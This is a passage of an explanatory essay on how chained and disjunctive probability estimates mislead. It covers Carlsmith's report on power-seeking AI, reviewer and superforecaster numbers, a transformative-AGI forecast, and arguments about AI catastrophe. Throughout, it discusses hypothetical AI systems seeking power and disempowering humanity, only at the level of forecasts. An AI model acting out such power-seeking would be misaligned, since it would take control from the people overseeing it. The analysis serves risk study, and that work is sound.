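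Carlsmith rounds the total to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. He isn't confident in this estimate. Using low and high guesses for the premises, he got totals from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give a reason. The closest he came was writing to Nate Soares of MIRI, who had reviewed a draft, that he was thinking of revising the fifth premise because scenarios with a trillion dollars of damage and scenarios where humanity loses control might overlap more than he had assumed. That premise would have to rise from 40% to 78% to bring the total to 10% on its own.

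### Preparing for the objection

Carlsmith cites both Yudkowsky and Kaufman on the multiple-stage fallacy, and he words every premise after the first as conditional on the ones before. He also lists three ways his method could still go wrong: he might fail to imagine updating on the earlier premises, he might be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion might be true even if a premise is false. He accepts the last of these outright and calls his total a lower bound.

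But he didn't think the answer was to stop breaking the argument into premises. Someone who compresses it into one or two premises, or forecasts the conclusion directly, can hide how many things must happen for the conclusion to be true. Some outcomes do require many things to happen, and a bias in one method doesn't show that another method is better.

In an appendix, he restated the argument with three premises: APS systems become possible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than attractive unsafe ones (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, which he again rounded to 5%. He also wrote "positive" versions, in which each premise is a way for things to turn out fine, which give about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

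These versions are a weak test of bias, since Carlsmith adjusted the numbers to agree with each other. The shorter version still comes out slightly below 5.1%, though it should be at least that high, because its three premises are true whenever all six of the originals are. The difference is only rounding, but it shows that he was fitting the new numbers to the old total. He also doubted that the exercise did much, as he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

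### Twelve reviewers and a group of superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people, including philosophers and AI researchers, to review the report, and twelve let it publish their comments. On the review form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it said it wanted only "a loose sense" of how reviewers viewed each claim.

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Twenty-one took part. They first made forecasts alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023. The table shows their median forecasts.

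| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Own total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | over 77% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
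| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none | 1.7% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
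| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |

The twelfth reviewer, an academic computer scientist, skipped the third premise and put the total probability below 0.001%. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah filled in his own numbers before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he then thought should be nearer 4%.

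Most reviewers' overall estimates match the product of their premise probabilities, so they probably multiplied and accepted the answer. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate is 65%. He worried about the multiple-stage fallacy and thought people should give some weight to the pessimists' opinions.

The software engineer gave one of the clearest examples of conditional thinking. The engineer expected early failures to prompt corrections, and so gave trillion-dollar damage only a 10% chance, but put the chance of humanity losing power at 90% if that damage happened anyway. The superforecasters also thought such damage unlikely, at 25%, but gave only a 5% chance that humanity would then lose power.

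The superforecasters' own total, 1%, is five times the product of their medians. This gap need not reflect the multiple-stage fallacy, because the median of a group's totals can differ from the product of its medians. In the ten complete rows for individual reviewers (excluding Carlsmith), the product of the medians is the larger figure, at about 13%, compared with about 6% for the median of the products.

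Carlsmith did not move his estimate far towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't changed his mind much, he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics. Using his 95% for that premise instead of their 40% would raise the product of their estimates to only 0.5%.

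They also estimated a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together those estimates imply a risk of about 2.4%, over a much longer period.

### Soares's argument about the structure

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report but thought its 5% estimate was much too low. He gave the three premises in the appendix probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. Most of the disagreement was about AI. He expected systems to pass quickly from harmless to overwhelmingly dangerous, and he doubted that governments would learn from an early disaster, citing their response to the coronavirus pandemic.

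But he also objected to the method. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will give each about 50% and get a result near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, 4.4%, and Soares worried that Carlsmith's probabilities were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

That coincidence is weak evidence, since many honest estimates would also fall between 1.6% and 12.5%. The other reviewers used the same six premises and reached estimates from 69% down to one in several million, so the structure doesn't determine the answer. It might still lower everyone's estimates by some factor.

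Soares tested himself for the same bias by guessing probabilities for all six premises, to the nearest 5%, and got 69% overall rather than 77%. He took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to make his later probabilities extreme enough. Rounding could account for most of the gap, though, because raising three of his answers by 2.5 points each, from 90%, 95% and 95%, gives 75% overall.

Soares dismissed the "positive" versions as a check because they allow many routes to survival and only one to catastrophe. By the same multiplication, a person who gives 50% to each of six ways of surviving will be 98% sure of surviving. He recommended also listing what survival requires. In his illustration, it requires at least 20 years to prepare (50%), an easy technical problem (75%) and a competent, safety-minded research culture (60%), which gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

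Carlsmith found the suggestion helpful, but replied that the 22.5% depends on all three things being necessary for survival. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years' warning, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Soares's illustration, like the six premises, can therefore be criticized for overlooking other routes to the outcome, which in this case would make survival look too unlikely.

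In the same exchange, Carlsmith argued that some claims require more than others, and that a forecaster has to divide the more demanding ones into more factors. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should have several. If one condition strongly affects several steps, Carlsmith would make it a premise of its own. In the nomination forecast, that premise might be that Trump was a really effective campaigner, with some probability left for his winning without being one.

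He tried this on his own subject with a two-premise argument, that AGI arrives by 2070 and that the pessimists at MIRI are right about what follows. On Soares's numbers, catastrophe has about a 90% chance once APS systems are possible. If Carlsmith gives that possibility 65%, then a 10% chance that Soares is right contributes 5.9% (0.65 × 0.1 × 0.9), already more than Carlsmith's whole estimate of 5.1%. His estimate therefore implies less than a 9% chance that Soares is right, even if there is no risk in the worlds where Soares is wrong.

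### Correlations between the reviewers' answers

aront, who blames the fallacy mostly on under-updating, used the reviewers' numbers as an illustration. For each pair of premises, aront calculated the correlation between the reviewers' log-odds, leaving out the computer scientist and spreading Soares's three answers over the six premises. aront singled out two pairs. Reviewers who thought safe systems much harder to build (premise 3) tended to think that power-seeking would end in humanity losing control (premise 5). Those who expected strong incentives (premise 2) tended to expect trillion-dollar failures (premise 4).

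aront traces the first pair to a general expectation of sudden jumps, and the second to a belief that society bends to powerful incentives.

Repeating the calculation with Soares's answers divided evenly gives a positive correlation for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, though one is barely above zero. The correlation is 0.93 for premises 3 and 5, and 0.76 for premises 2 and 4. Fifteen fair coin flips would give 13 or more heads about 0.4% of the time, but the pairs aren't independent, because each premise appears in five of them. aront ran a significance test of this kind and then said that people should put almost no trust in it.

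The sample is only eleven people, and two of them, Thorstad and Soares, are outliers. Without them, the correlations for the two pairs fall to 0.68 and 0.61. With nine people, a measured correlation of 0.61 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.9. The reviewers also weren't a random sample, and aront chose the two pairs after seeing the results.

Still, the correlations matter a great deal to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. Suppose she trusts the ten with complete answers equally. She could average their answers to each premise, but each premise that comes true should shift her trust towards the reviewers who expected it:

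| Premise | Average answer | Average after shifting trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 71% | 69% |
| 3 | 56% | 67% |
| 4 | 61% | 74% |
| 5 | 57% | 81% |
| 6 | 85% | 96% |
| Product | 7.6% | 17% |

The 17% is also the simple average of the ten products. Once the first five premises have come true, she places 82% of her trust in Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland, up from 30% at the start. Removing Soares lowers the two totals to 5.6% and 11%, but the second is still about twice the first.

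None of this shows that any single reviewer made a mistake. Lifland's 80% for the fifth premise may already include everything he would conclude from the first four, and a person who is sure of one picture of AI can treat the remaining uncertainties as independent. The correlations may also have simpler causes. Some people give higher numbers to everything, some may have picked numbers to fit a total they already had in mind, and some read the terms differently. Soares, for example, said he used his own idea of a dangerous system instead of Carlsmith's definition.

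A lack of correlation wouldn't prove much either, because what reviewers disagree about can differ from what each of them is unsure about. If every reviewer had given two premises 50% each, their answers would have no correlation, yet each might have believed that the two premises would be true or false together.

Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in his reply to Soares. He saw no connection in the world itself between how hard it is to make AI safe and how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond. The strongest links he could find were between his own beliefs, because if one prediction by Yudkowsky and his colleagues came true, he would trust their other predictions more.

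### Which errors apply

Carlsmith multiplied conditional probabilities, but he may have updated too little on the earlier premises. The spread among the reviewers suggests that this is easy to do. If his own uncertainty was as wide as the disagreement among the ten reviewers, and he had ignored what the earlier premises implied for the later ones, the correct total would be 2.2 times his, or 11%. The real effect was probably smaller, because his conditional wording and his explanations make it unlikely that he ignored those implications entirely.

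He gave one premise 95%, so he was willing to use high numbers. The 80% for incentives is the most disputed of the estimates that may be too low. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter mocked the report for giving "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another replied that this was false, because the premise is about strong incentives to build APS systems, a narrower class than agentic AI. The first commenter accepted the correction.

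The commenter who made the correction would have given the premise about 90%, or perhaps 95%. A third person offered to bet on it and proposed annual spending of more than $1 billion as a reasonable definition of a strong incentive. The reply was that "strong" should mean far more than that, and that some other kind of system might be more competitive by the time anyone could build APS systems. Both seem to have agreed that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system. Much of the disagreement arose because Carlsmith gives little indication of what counts as a strong incentive.

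Raising the probability of the second premise to 95% would bring the total only to 6.1%. Even if the first two premises were certain, the total would be only 9.9%.

The commenter who corrected the misreading still thought the report committed the fallacy, because AI systems could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. Carlsmith had already noted that someone might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, that people might deploy dangerous systems by accident, and that systems outside his definition might seek power. According to aront, people could also lose control to large networks of AI systems that are each well behaved. The incentives premise is therefore not strictly required, and neither is the third, since people could mishandle an easy problem.

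By contrast, any catastrophe of this kind would almost have to involve a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power. Carlsmith told Soares that the routes his premises miss account for well under half of the risk. He added one or two percentage points for these routes, which implies that they make up roughly a sixth to a quarter of it. His definition excludes misuse by people. Lifland gave 30% for Carlsmith's kind of catastrophe and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe brought about by AI.

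| Change to Carlsmith's answers | Total |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 2 at 95% | 6.1% |
| Premises 1 and 2 both at 95% | 8.9% |
| Premise 5 at 60% | 7.7% |
| Other routes supply a quarter of the risk | 6.9% |
| Other routes supply half of the risk | 10% |
| Dependence as strong as among the ten reviewers, wholly neglected until now | 11% |
| Premise 2 at 95%, premise 5 at 60%, and other routes supplying a quarter | 12% |

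The last row combines moderate corrections for all three errors and reaches about the level that Carlsmith adopted in 2022. This match doesn't show that he was correcting for the fallacy, since he may instead have changed his mind about AI.

Some corrections would lower the total. In a later essay, Carlsmith conceded that high-level arguments for AI risk, including his report, rarely look closely at an AI's motives or at the trade-offs it would face in deciding whether to seek power. A commenter added that the report leaves out the AI's own weighing of costs and benefits, which might lead it to decide against a takeover. The fourth and fifth premises already cover what the systems do, whatever their reasons, so no extra premise is needed, but the omission is a reason to think that their probabilities of 65% and 40% might be too high.

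Soares's 69% is 13 times Carlsmith's product, far more than the corrections in the table can explain. Premises 3 and 5 alone account for a factor of 5.3, and Soares had substantive reasons for his higher figures on both. The superforecasters' estimate is lower than Carlsmith's entirely because of the last three premises. They thought the first three were about twice as likely to all hold as he did, but that the rest were about 50 times less likely to hold if those did.

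## Other AI forecasts built as chains

Carlsmith's chain has six premises and ends in a catastrophe. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses ten steps to forecast a technology. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy and took their definition of transformative AGI from the contest. It is roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. An AI that could do every task but cost more than human workers would not qualify, nor would a cheap one that did some jobs well and others badly.

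They gave each event a probability conditional on the ones above it:

| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| They invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
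| They massively scale up production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that even 3% was unlikely, and that getting above 10% would take unreasonably high probabilities for the individual factors. For ten factors to give a product of 10%, their geometric mean has to be about 79%, and theirs is 58%.

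### Taiwan, regulation and the order of events

One commenter called the essay "a central example of the multiple stage fallacy" and looked for specific errors in its conditional probabilities. The essay's 30% chance of derailment by war rests heavily on Taiwan, a crucial source of chips today. But by that point in the chain, the world has massively scaled up chip production, so Taiwan would probably matter much less. Extensive regulation would slow research on both algorithms and hardware, so it is less likely in a world where all the technical events are happening.

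The commenter also saw a problem with timing. The essay gives the five technical events a joint probability of about 1%. If that is right, then in the cases where they do all happen by 2043, they will mostly happen just before then, which leaves little time for a war or a pandemic to intervene. Yet the essay gives a 62% chance that something derails progress.

One of the two authors replied that derailments come before transformative AGI and alter the path to it. The calculation multiplies the probability of reaching transformative AGI if nothing derails progress by the probability of avoiding derailment in a world otherwise on track. This is a valid use of the chain rule and resolves the objection about timing, but not the one about Taiwan, because a world on track for 2043 would be building chip factories well before then. The author accepted this as "a great criticism" and said that they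 had perhaps anchored too much on today's distribution of chip production.

The concession hardly changes the forecast:

| Change to the essay's probabilities | Product |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.4% |
| War avoided 90% of the time | 0.5% |
| War and regulation each avoided 90% of the time | 0.7% |
| No derailment possible | 1.1% |
| Running cost at 50% | 1.2% |
| Running cost at 50%, chips and power at 80% | 2.2% |
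| Running cost at 50%, chips and power at 80%, war and regulation each avoided 90% of the time | 3.6% |

Removing all five derailments would multiply the forecast by only 2.7. The forecast is low mostly because of the technical events, and the 16% for running cost lowers it more than any other estimate.

### How far the technical events depend on one another

Another commenter suspected that cheap inference (running a trained model at low cost) and mass production of chips were strongly correlated, so that multiplying their probabilities gave too low a figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the correlation was massive but said they had allowed for it. They said their 46% for chip production assumed the earlier events had happened, and would otherwise have been "much, much lower". So they didn't neglect dependence, and the dispute is about whether they adjusted for it enough.

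In the same discussion, a reader argued that a world heading for transformative AGI by 2043 should already have very capable AI in 2030 and 2035, which would speed up the other steps. The author agreed that progress would be gradual but expected the speed-up to be modest. If AI cheaply did half the work of a 400-person lab, the staff could do the work of 800, but the parts AI did badly would still hold them back. He thought even human-level AI at human cost might change little at first, because companies could already hire many more clever people and choose not to. The reader replied that such an AI could work around the clock, copy itself and pass on what it had learned. If the reader is right, several of the later probabilities should rise together.

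The author had a further reason not to raise them. If training an early AGI takes between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations, that AGI cannot help build the chips used to train it. But if people had invented the algorithms, the world would probably have invested heavily in AI for years, and would therefore be more likely to have built the factories, with or without an AGI's help.

### Trading one event off against another

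A critical comment under the essay described its case as "unnecessarily conjunctive". The commenter compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities is above its mean by calculating the chance that all five are above their own means. If the quantities are independent, the sum has a 50% chance of being above its mean, but the chance that all five are above theirs is only about 3%. Similarly, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips.

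The author answered that they had multiplied conditional probabilities, not unconditional ones. That doesn't meet the objection. In the comparison, each quantity has a 50% chance of being above its mean whatever the others do, so the conditional probabilities are correct and their product is still 3%. But that 3% is the probability that all five quantities are above their means, and the forecaster wanted to know about their sum.

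The essay does allow for some of this by combining software and hardware gains in its running-cost event, and the commenter later added a note calling part of the criticism unfair for that reason. But a large enough software gain could also reduce the number of chips the world needs, and the essay lists mass production of chips and power as a separate requirement. The same commenter objected to the essay's estimate of the computation an AGI would need, saying that AI already matched people on many visual tasks with far less computing power than the essay's comparison with the brain seemed to imply. If that estimate is too high, the 16% is too low however the forecast is structured.

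### Shocks that help

The critic who raised Taiwan also noticed that the essay includes dramatic events that could derail progress, such as a depression, but none that could put it back on track, such as a boom. The critic suggested three "rerailments", each with a 5% chance of putting the world on track when it otherwise would not be: an international race to build AGI, an expensive superintelligent system that makes the missing discoveries, and economic growth that greatly increases investment in AI. The chance that at least one of them does so is 14%, which raises the forecast from 0.4% to just over 14%. At 1% each, they would still raise it to about 3%. War over Taiwan could also be a rerailment, and another commenter guessed that an invasion had a 20% chance of making transformative AGI by 2043 more likely.

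The author replied that they had not assigned these scenarios an explicit probability, and that doing so was "very reasonable" and gives much higher numbers. This concession seems more generous than necessary. If the five technical events were independent at the essay's probabilities, at least two of them would be missing about 89% of the time. A shock would usually have to supply several missing pieces at once, so 5% for each kind of shock is high for anyone who accepts the rest of the essay. The critic granted that on the essay's numbers the world would often miss by decades, which makes derailment easier than rescue. Still, a 0.4% forecast requires almost complete confidence that no such rescue will happen, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders hadn't argued for that.

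### The forecast in late 2026

AI systems have improved a great deal since the essay appeared, especially at computer-based work. That is evidence mainly about algorithms, and raising the 60% for algorithms to 100% raises the forecast only to 0.7%. Treating learning speed as certain too gives 1.7%. Treating running cost as certain as well, which leaves only robots, chips, power and the derailments in doubt, gives 10%.

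Forecasters can test these figures the way Yudkowsky tested Silver's in March 2016. If the algorithms, fast learning and low running costs all arrive in the next few years, the essay's remaining factors imply a one in ten chance of the rest, which can be compared with other estimates made at the time. The comparison will be less clean than it was for Trump, because the essay's events don't have to happen in order. Chip production is rising while the algorithms are still changing, and a company could meet the price for some kinds of work long before it did so for nearly all of them.

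Impressive progress in AI would not be enough to refute the forecast. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected massive progress, and they said that even unambiguous superhuman AGI would not meet their definition if it was too expensive. One of them found it hard to imagine an AI learning to teach children to swim by practising on thousands of children in parallel. An AI that could do every office job but not that sort of work would also fall short of their definition. Dangerous AI, or AI that causes job losses, could arrive much earlier, so the 0.4% is not an estimate of the probability of either.

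### A 2.6% estimate of catastrophe

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger whose five-stage estimate Harms criticized, made that estimate in a review, *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. The stages are things that might prevent catastrophe, each with a probability that assumes the others fail:

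| What might prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does | Catastrophe still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better methods of making them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| An AI does something alarming and people shut it down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

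The 2.6% covers only AI that acts against its makers' wishes. The blogger put the chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent loss of power in some other way at perhaps 8%. The blogger called even a 2.6% risk insane, comparing it to roughly the risk of being driven by a ten-year-old.

To show how doubts accumulate, the reviewer notes that if each of five stages has a 90% chance of going wrong, the chance that all five go wrong is only 59%. A reader objected that errors in those five predictions would be correlated. But the reviewer says the review's own figures are conditional, so the objection applies only if the reviewer failed to condition properly, as Harms tried to show.

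### Double counting

Harms's best evidence is the overlap between the reasons given for the two 70% figures. The case for the first figure, for ordinary training, is that rewarding good behaviour in many environments produces well-behaved AI, and that reading the models' written reasoning shows nothing sinister. The case for the second, for better methods, again includes directing the AI's drives through reinforcement, training it in many environments and reading its reasoning. But by then the chain has assumed that ordinary training failed, so the same reasons should count for much less. Harms thought it more natural to merge the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success.

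The review implies a 91% chance that people make superintelligence safe in time, since 0.3 × 0.3 leaves a 9% chance that both fail. Someone who would hesitate to state that 91% directly should lower one of the 70% figures.

A commenter objected that Harms had taken the review to refer only to reinforcement learning from human feedback, when it referred to current methods in general. Harms confirmed this with the blogger and corrected his essay. The broader reading makes the double counting worse, because it puts more of the methods into the stage that has already failed.

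Harms was less careful with the 60% for an alarming incident followed by a shutdown. He listed five things that have to go right: the AI is scary, people notice, they band together to stop it, they win, and they ban the technology more or less permanently. He then quoted the blogger's own arithmetic, that five steps at 80% give about one in three. Harms's own objection applies here. An AI scary enough to unite the world is very unlikely to go unnoticed, and a coalition strong enough to win is well placed to impose a ban, so the later probabilities should be well above 80%. He may still be right that 60% is too high, since his doubt that governments would agree to a ban doesn't depend on the multiplication.

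Accepting either criticism raises the total risk. If the failure of ordinary training lowers the chance that better methods work from 70% to 40%, the risk is 5.2%. If the chance of a shutdown is one in three instead of 60%, the risk is 4.3%. With both changes, it is 8.6%.

### The reviewer's answer

The blogger also defended his method by pointing out that forecasters can make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the many probabilities an argument needs. The review contrasts its stages with Silver's, because Trump would very likely pass the remaining stages if he passed the first three, while people would still have several good chances if an AI turned out unsafe. That distinction is fair, but an unsafe AI would also be evidence that safety is harder than the optimists thought, and the review gives the next stage the same 70%.

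The review's strongest argument against its own estimate of 2.6% is that giving some weight to a high estimate raises a low one much more than giving the same weight to an estimate of zero lowers it. Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander put the risk at about a third, and a one in ten chance that they are right raises 2.6% to 5.7%. The blogger replied that considerable uncertainty about many steps would still leave the total near 2.6%, and that the people with high estimates hold unusual views in several areas. But if those views come from one picture of AI, each stage that fails should move the later probabilities towards theirs.

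Harms objected to the first reply with a chain of his own. Suppose someone estimates the chance of surviving superintelligence one year at a time. Knowing nothing about 2093, they give survival in that year a 99% chance, the same as every other year. Over a hundred years, the chance of catastrophe is then 63%. Multiplying many steps that each carry a small doubt can make catastrophe look likely as easily as unlikely.

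Harms would prefer two stages. The first is that people might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of an alarming incident. The second is that if they do build it, things might turn out fine. With the shutdowns moved into the first stage, the review's numbers give a 3.0% risk if people build superintelligence. Harms thinks anyone who puts that risk below 5% is overconfident or uninformed.

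### Survival stories and branching trees

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) also multiplies the probabilities that safeguards fail, as Bentham's Bulldog did. It estimates the probability that AI destroys humanity by considering four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. Extremely powerful systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each of these has a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is about 6%. At 90%, it is about 66%.

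The commentary *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* argues for the change of starting point because a decision-maker who begins by assuming doom can divide the ways of being saved more clearly. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, uses the same paper as a reminder of the philosophical limits of "linear" models of risk. One practical limit is that a single chain gives each safeguard only one probability, although a ban, for example, might be much easier to enforce if only a few companies could build such systems.

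A tree can represent that difference. *We made a map of the doom debate* divides its estimate into branches for different kinds of world, such as one with a single dominant AI. Each branch shows the probability that this kind of world occurs and ends in catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe if it occurs. The tool also calculates how much the total changes when the user changes any one number.

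By the same calculation, raising the chance that ordinary training fails by ten percentage points adds 0.9 points to the 2.6% estimate, while raising the chance that the AI can disempower everyone by ten points adds 0.3. But this calculation changes one number and holds the rest fixed. Someone who became more pessimistic about ordinary training would probably become more pessimistic about the better methods too. Raising both chances of failure by ten points adds 2.0 points, bringing the total to 4.6%.

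## Arguments from many dangers and from many safeguards

A forecaster who lists dangers instead of requirements can overestimate the total risk by neglecting dependence. Suppose a couple list ten things that could ruin their wedding and give each a 10% chance. The event that at least one of them happens is called a disjunction. Its probability is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% if the ten are independent, but 10% if they always happen together.

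A trouble-free wedding has to avoid all ten problems, so its probability is calculated like that of a chain of steps. If each problem has a 10% chance of happening, multiplying the ten 90% chances of avoiding them gives 35%, which is too low if the problems tend to occur together. Suppose they are linked only through the wedding planner, who has an 80% chance of being good. Each problem has a 1% chance of happening if she is good and a 46% chance if she is bad. Every problem still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls from 65% to 28%.

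If we don't know how the dangers depend on each other, the chance that at least one occurs can be anywhere from the largest single probability to the sum of them all (or 100%, if the sum is higher). A list with one likely danger is therefore much better evidence of high overall risk than a list of unlikely ones. If one danger has a 60% chance, the chance of at least one can't be below 60%, however the others relate to it.

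One online post describes a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into mutually exclusive cases, slightly overestimates each and adds them up. Ten cases at 3% each add up to 30%, but at 6% each they add up to 60%. According to the post, people seldom do this sum explicitly and instead say that the case for something "is disjunctive", which leaves the overestimate implicit. They also lose a check, because a written sum of exclusive cases must be wrong if it exceeds 100%, whereas a product that is too small still looks like a valid probability.

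When the dangers can happen together, a disjunctive argument can go wrong in this way even if its components are accurate, as the wedding shows, though according to the post this happens only when the components are overestimated. People also don't always guess too high. In Fischhoff's spinner experiments, their direct estimates of the chance of at least one success were much too low. Overestimates are more likely when someone calculates from a long list than when they estimate the overall chance directly.

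### The first critical try

Some pessimists about AI argue that people will get only one attempt at making a system safe once it is powerful enough to defeat them. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a dialogue about this between two invented characters. Doomimir, the pessimist, calls the period when people can still correct AI systems "Before" and the period when they can't "After". He supposes that two dozen things change from one period to the next. He argues that even if developers anticipate three-quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will fail on the first critical try, and they will have no solutions for the changes they missed.

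Simplicia, the other character, asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy he has derided elsewhere, and gives the example of the 24 claims at 95% each. She adds that someone could have "proved" image generators impossible by listing everything they had to learn, such as hands, birds and pleasing combinations of colours. Those problems weren't independent, and image generators exist. She asks for a version of his argument that doesn't rely on two dozen independent things going right. He calls the question stupid, and the dialogue ends without an answer.

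Neither character puts numbers on the changes, but an example shows how much the result depends on assuming independence. Suppose the solutions for the 18 anticipated changes each work 95% of the time, and the other six changes each have a 50% chance of being harmless. If all 24 are independent, everything goes right 0.6% of the time. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that good behaviour learned Before carries over broadly to new situations, in which case each change has a 99% chance of being harmless. The chance that everything goes right is then at least 0.2 × 0.99²⁴ = 16%, about 25 times as high.

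A commenter replied that nobody got image generation right on the first try. Early generators produced crazy pictures, and people could improve them gradually because a bad picture does little harm. The reply weakens Simplicia's analogy, since Doomimir argues that failure After allows no second attempt. It doesn't show that the 24 changes are independent.

Another commenter argued that if a team notices and fixes one problem, then a second and a third, we should think it less likely that the team will prevent a fourth before it occurs. A record of preventing small problems in advance would be more encouraging. In the nomination forecast, Trump's early wins raised the probability of later ones. A record of successful repairs is different because it is evidence of skill at repairs, while the first critical try requires foresight.

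A third commenter pointed out that the period After might never arrive if people's methods of controlling AI keep up with its abilities. The commenter thought this alternative route to survival was no more feasible than making the systems safe on the same schedule.

### Soares on the "dual fallacy"

Soares, posting as So8res (2022), defended the disjunctive case in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, where he put the chance of catastrophe from AI with unintended goals above 90% within our lifetimes. He argued that survival is the narrow target, in reply to people who thought catastrophe was, and listed about fifteen things that have to go right. For example, a leading organization needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, researchers have to foresee every lethal problem, and nobody can leak the technology. Even if each of fifteen independent requirements had a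 90% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be only 21%.

He then raised the objection himself, calling it "the dual fallacy". He accepted that the requirements are correlated, especially "through the fact that the world is derpy", so the chance of survival is higher than the product. He wrote that no matter how many problems he lists, his estimate of that chance can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. But he thought he was unlikely to be wrong about that, again because of how governments had handled the coronavirus pandemic.

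This is a good answer to the charge of neglected dependence. If someone gives humanity a 10% chance of becoming competent, and a competent humanity a 98% chance of meeting each of the fifteen requirements, the chance of becoming competent and surviving is 7.4%. An estimate of catastrophe can therefore exceed 90% even after fully accounting for the shared factor. But the fifteen requirements then lower the chance of survival only from 10% to 7.4%. The forecast depends mainly on the 10%, and the handling of a pandemic is only indirect evidence for that figure.

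Among other objections, one reader thought the essay left out ways to survive, such as AGI being further off than Soares expected or an early accident prompting a huge effort to avert disaster. Soares had called the hope that an accident would wake people up wishful thinking. Another reader objected that Soares assumed, without stating it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. The second objection matters for any list of dangers, because an item belongs on the list only if it would be enough to cause the outcome.

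Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, defended that assumption. He argued that human scientific ability is far below what is possible, and that in Go, professionals last beat the best AI only a year after an AI first beat a professional. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) makes the claim explicitly disjunctive, on the grounds that an AI that can do science and engineering has many possible advantages over people, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one of them would be enough for the AI to quickly outperform people.

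This argument holds up well if at least one of those advantages is very likely to be enough by itself. If it relies on there being many advantages, the dependence between them matters again. For instance, if scientific progress depends mainly on slow physical experiments, speed and mathematical ability might both fall short for the same reason.

### Safeguards with a common cause of failure

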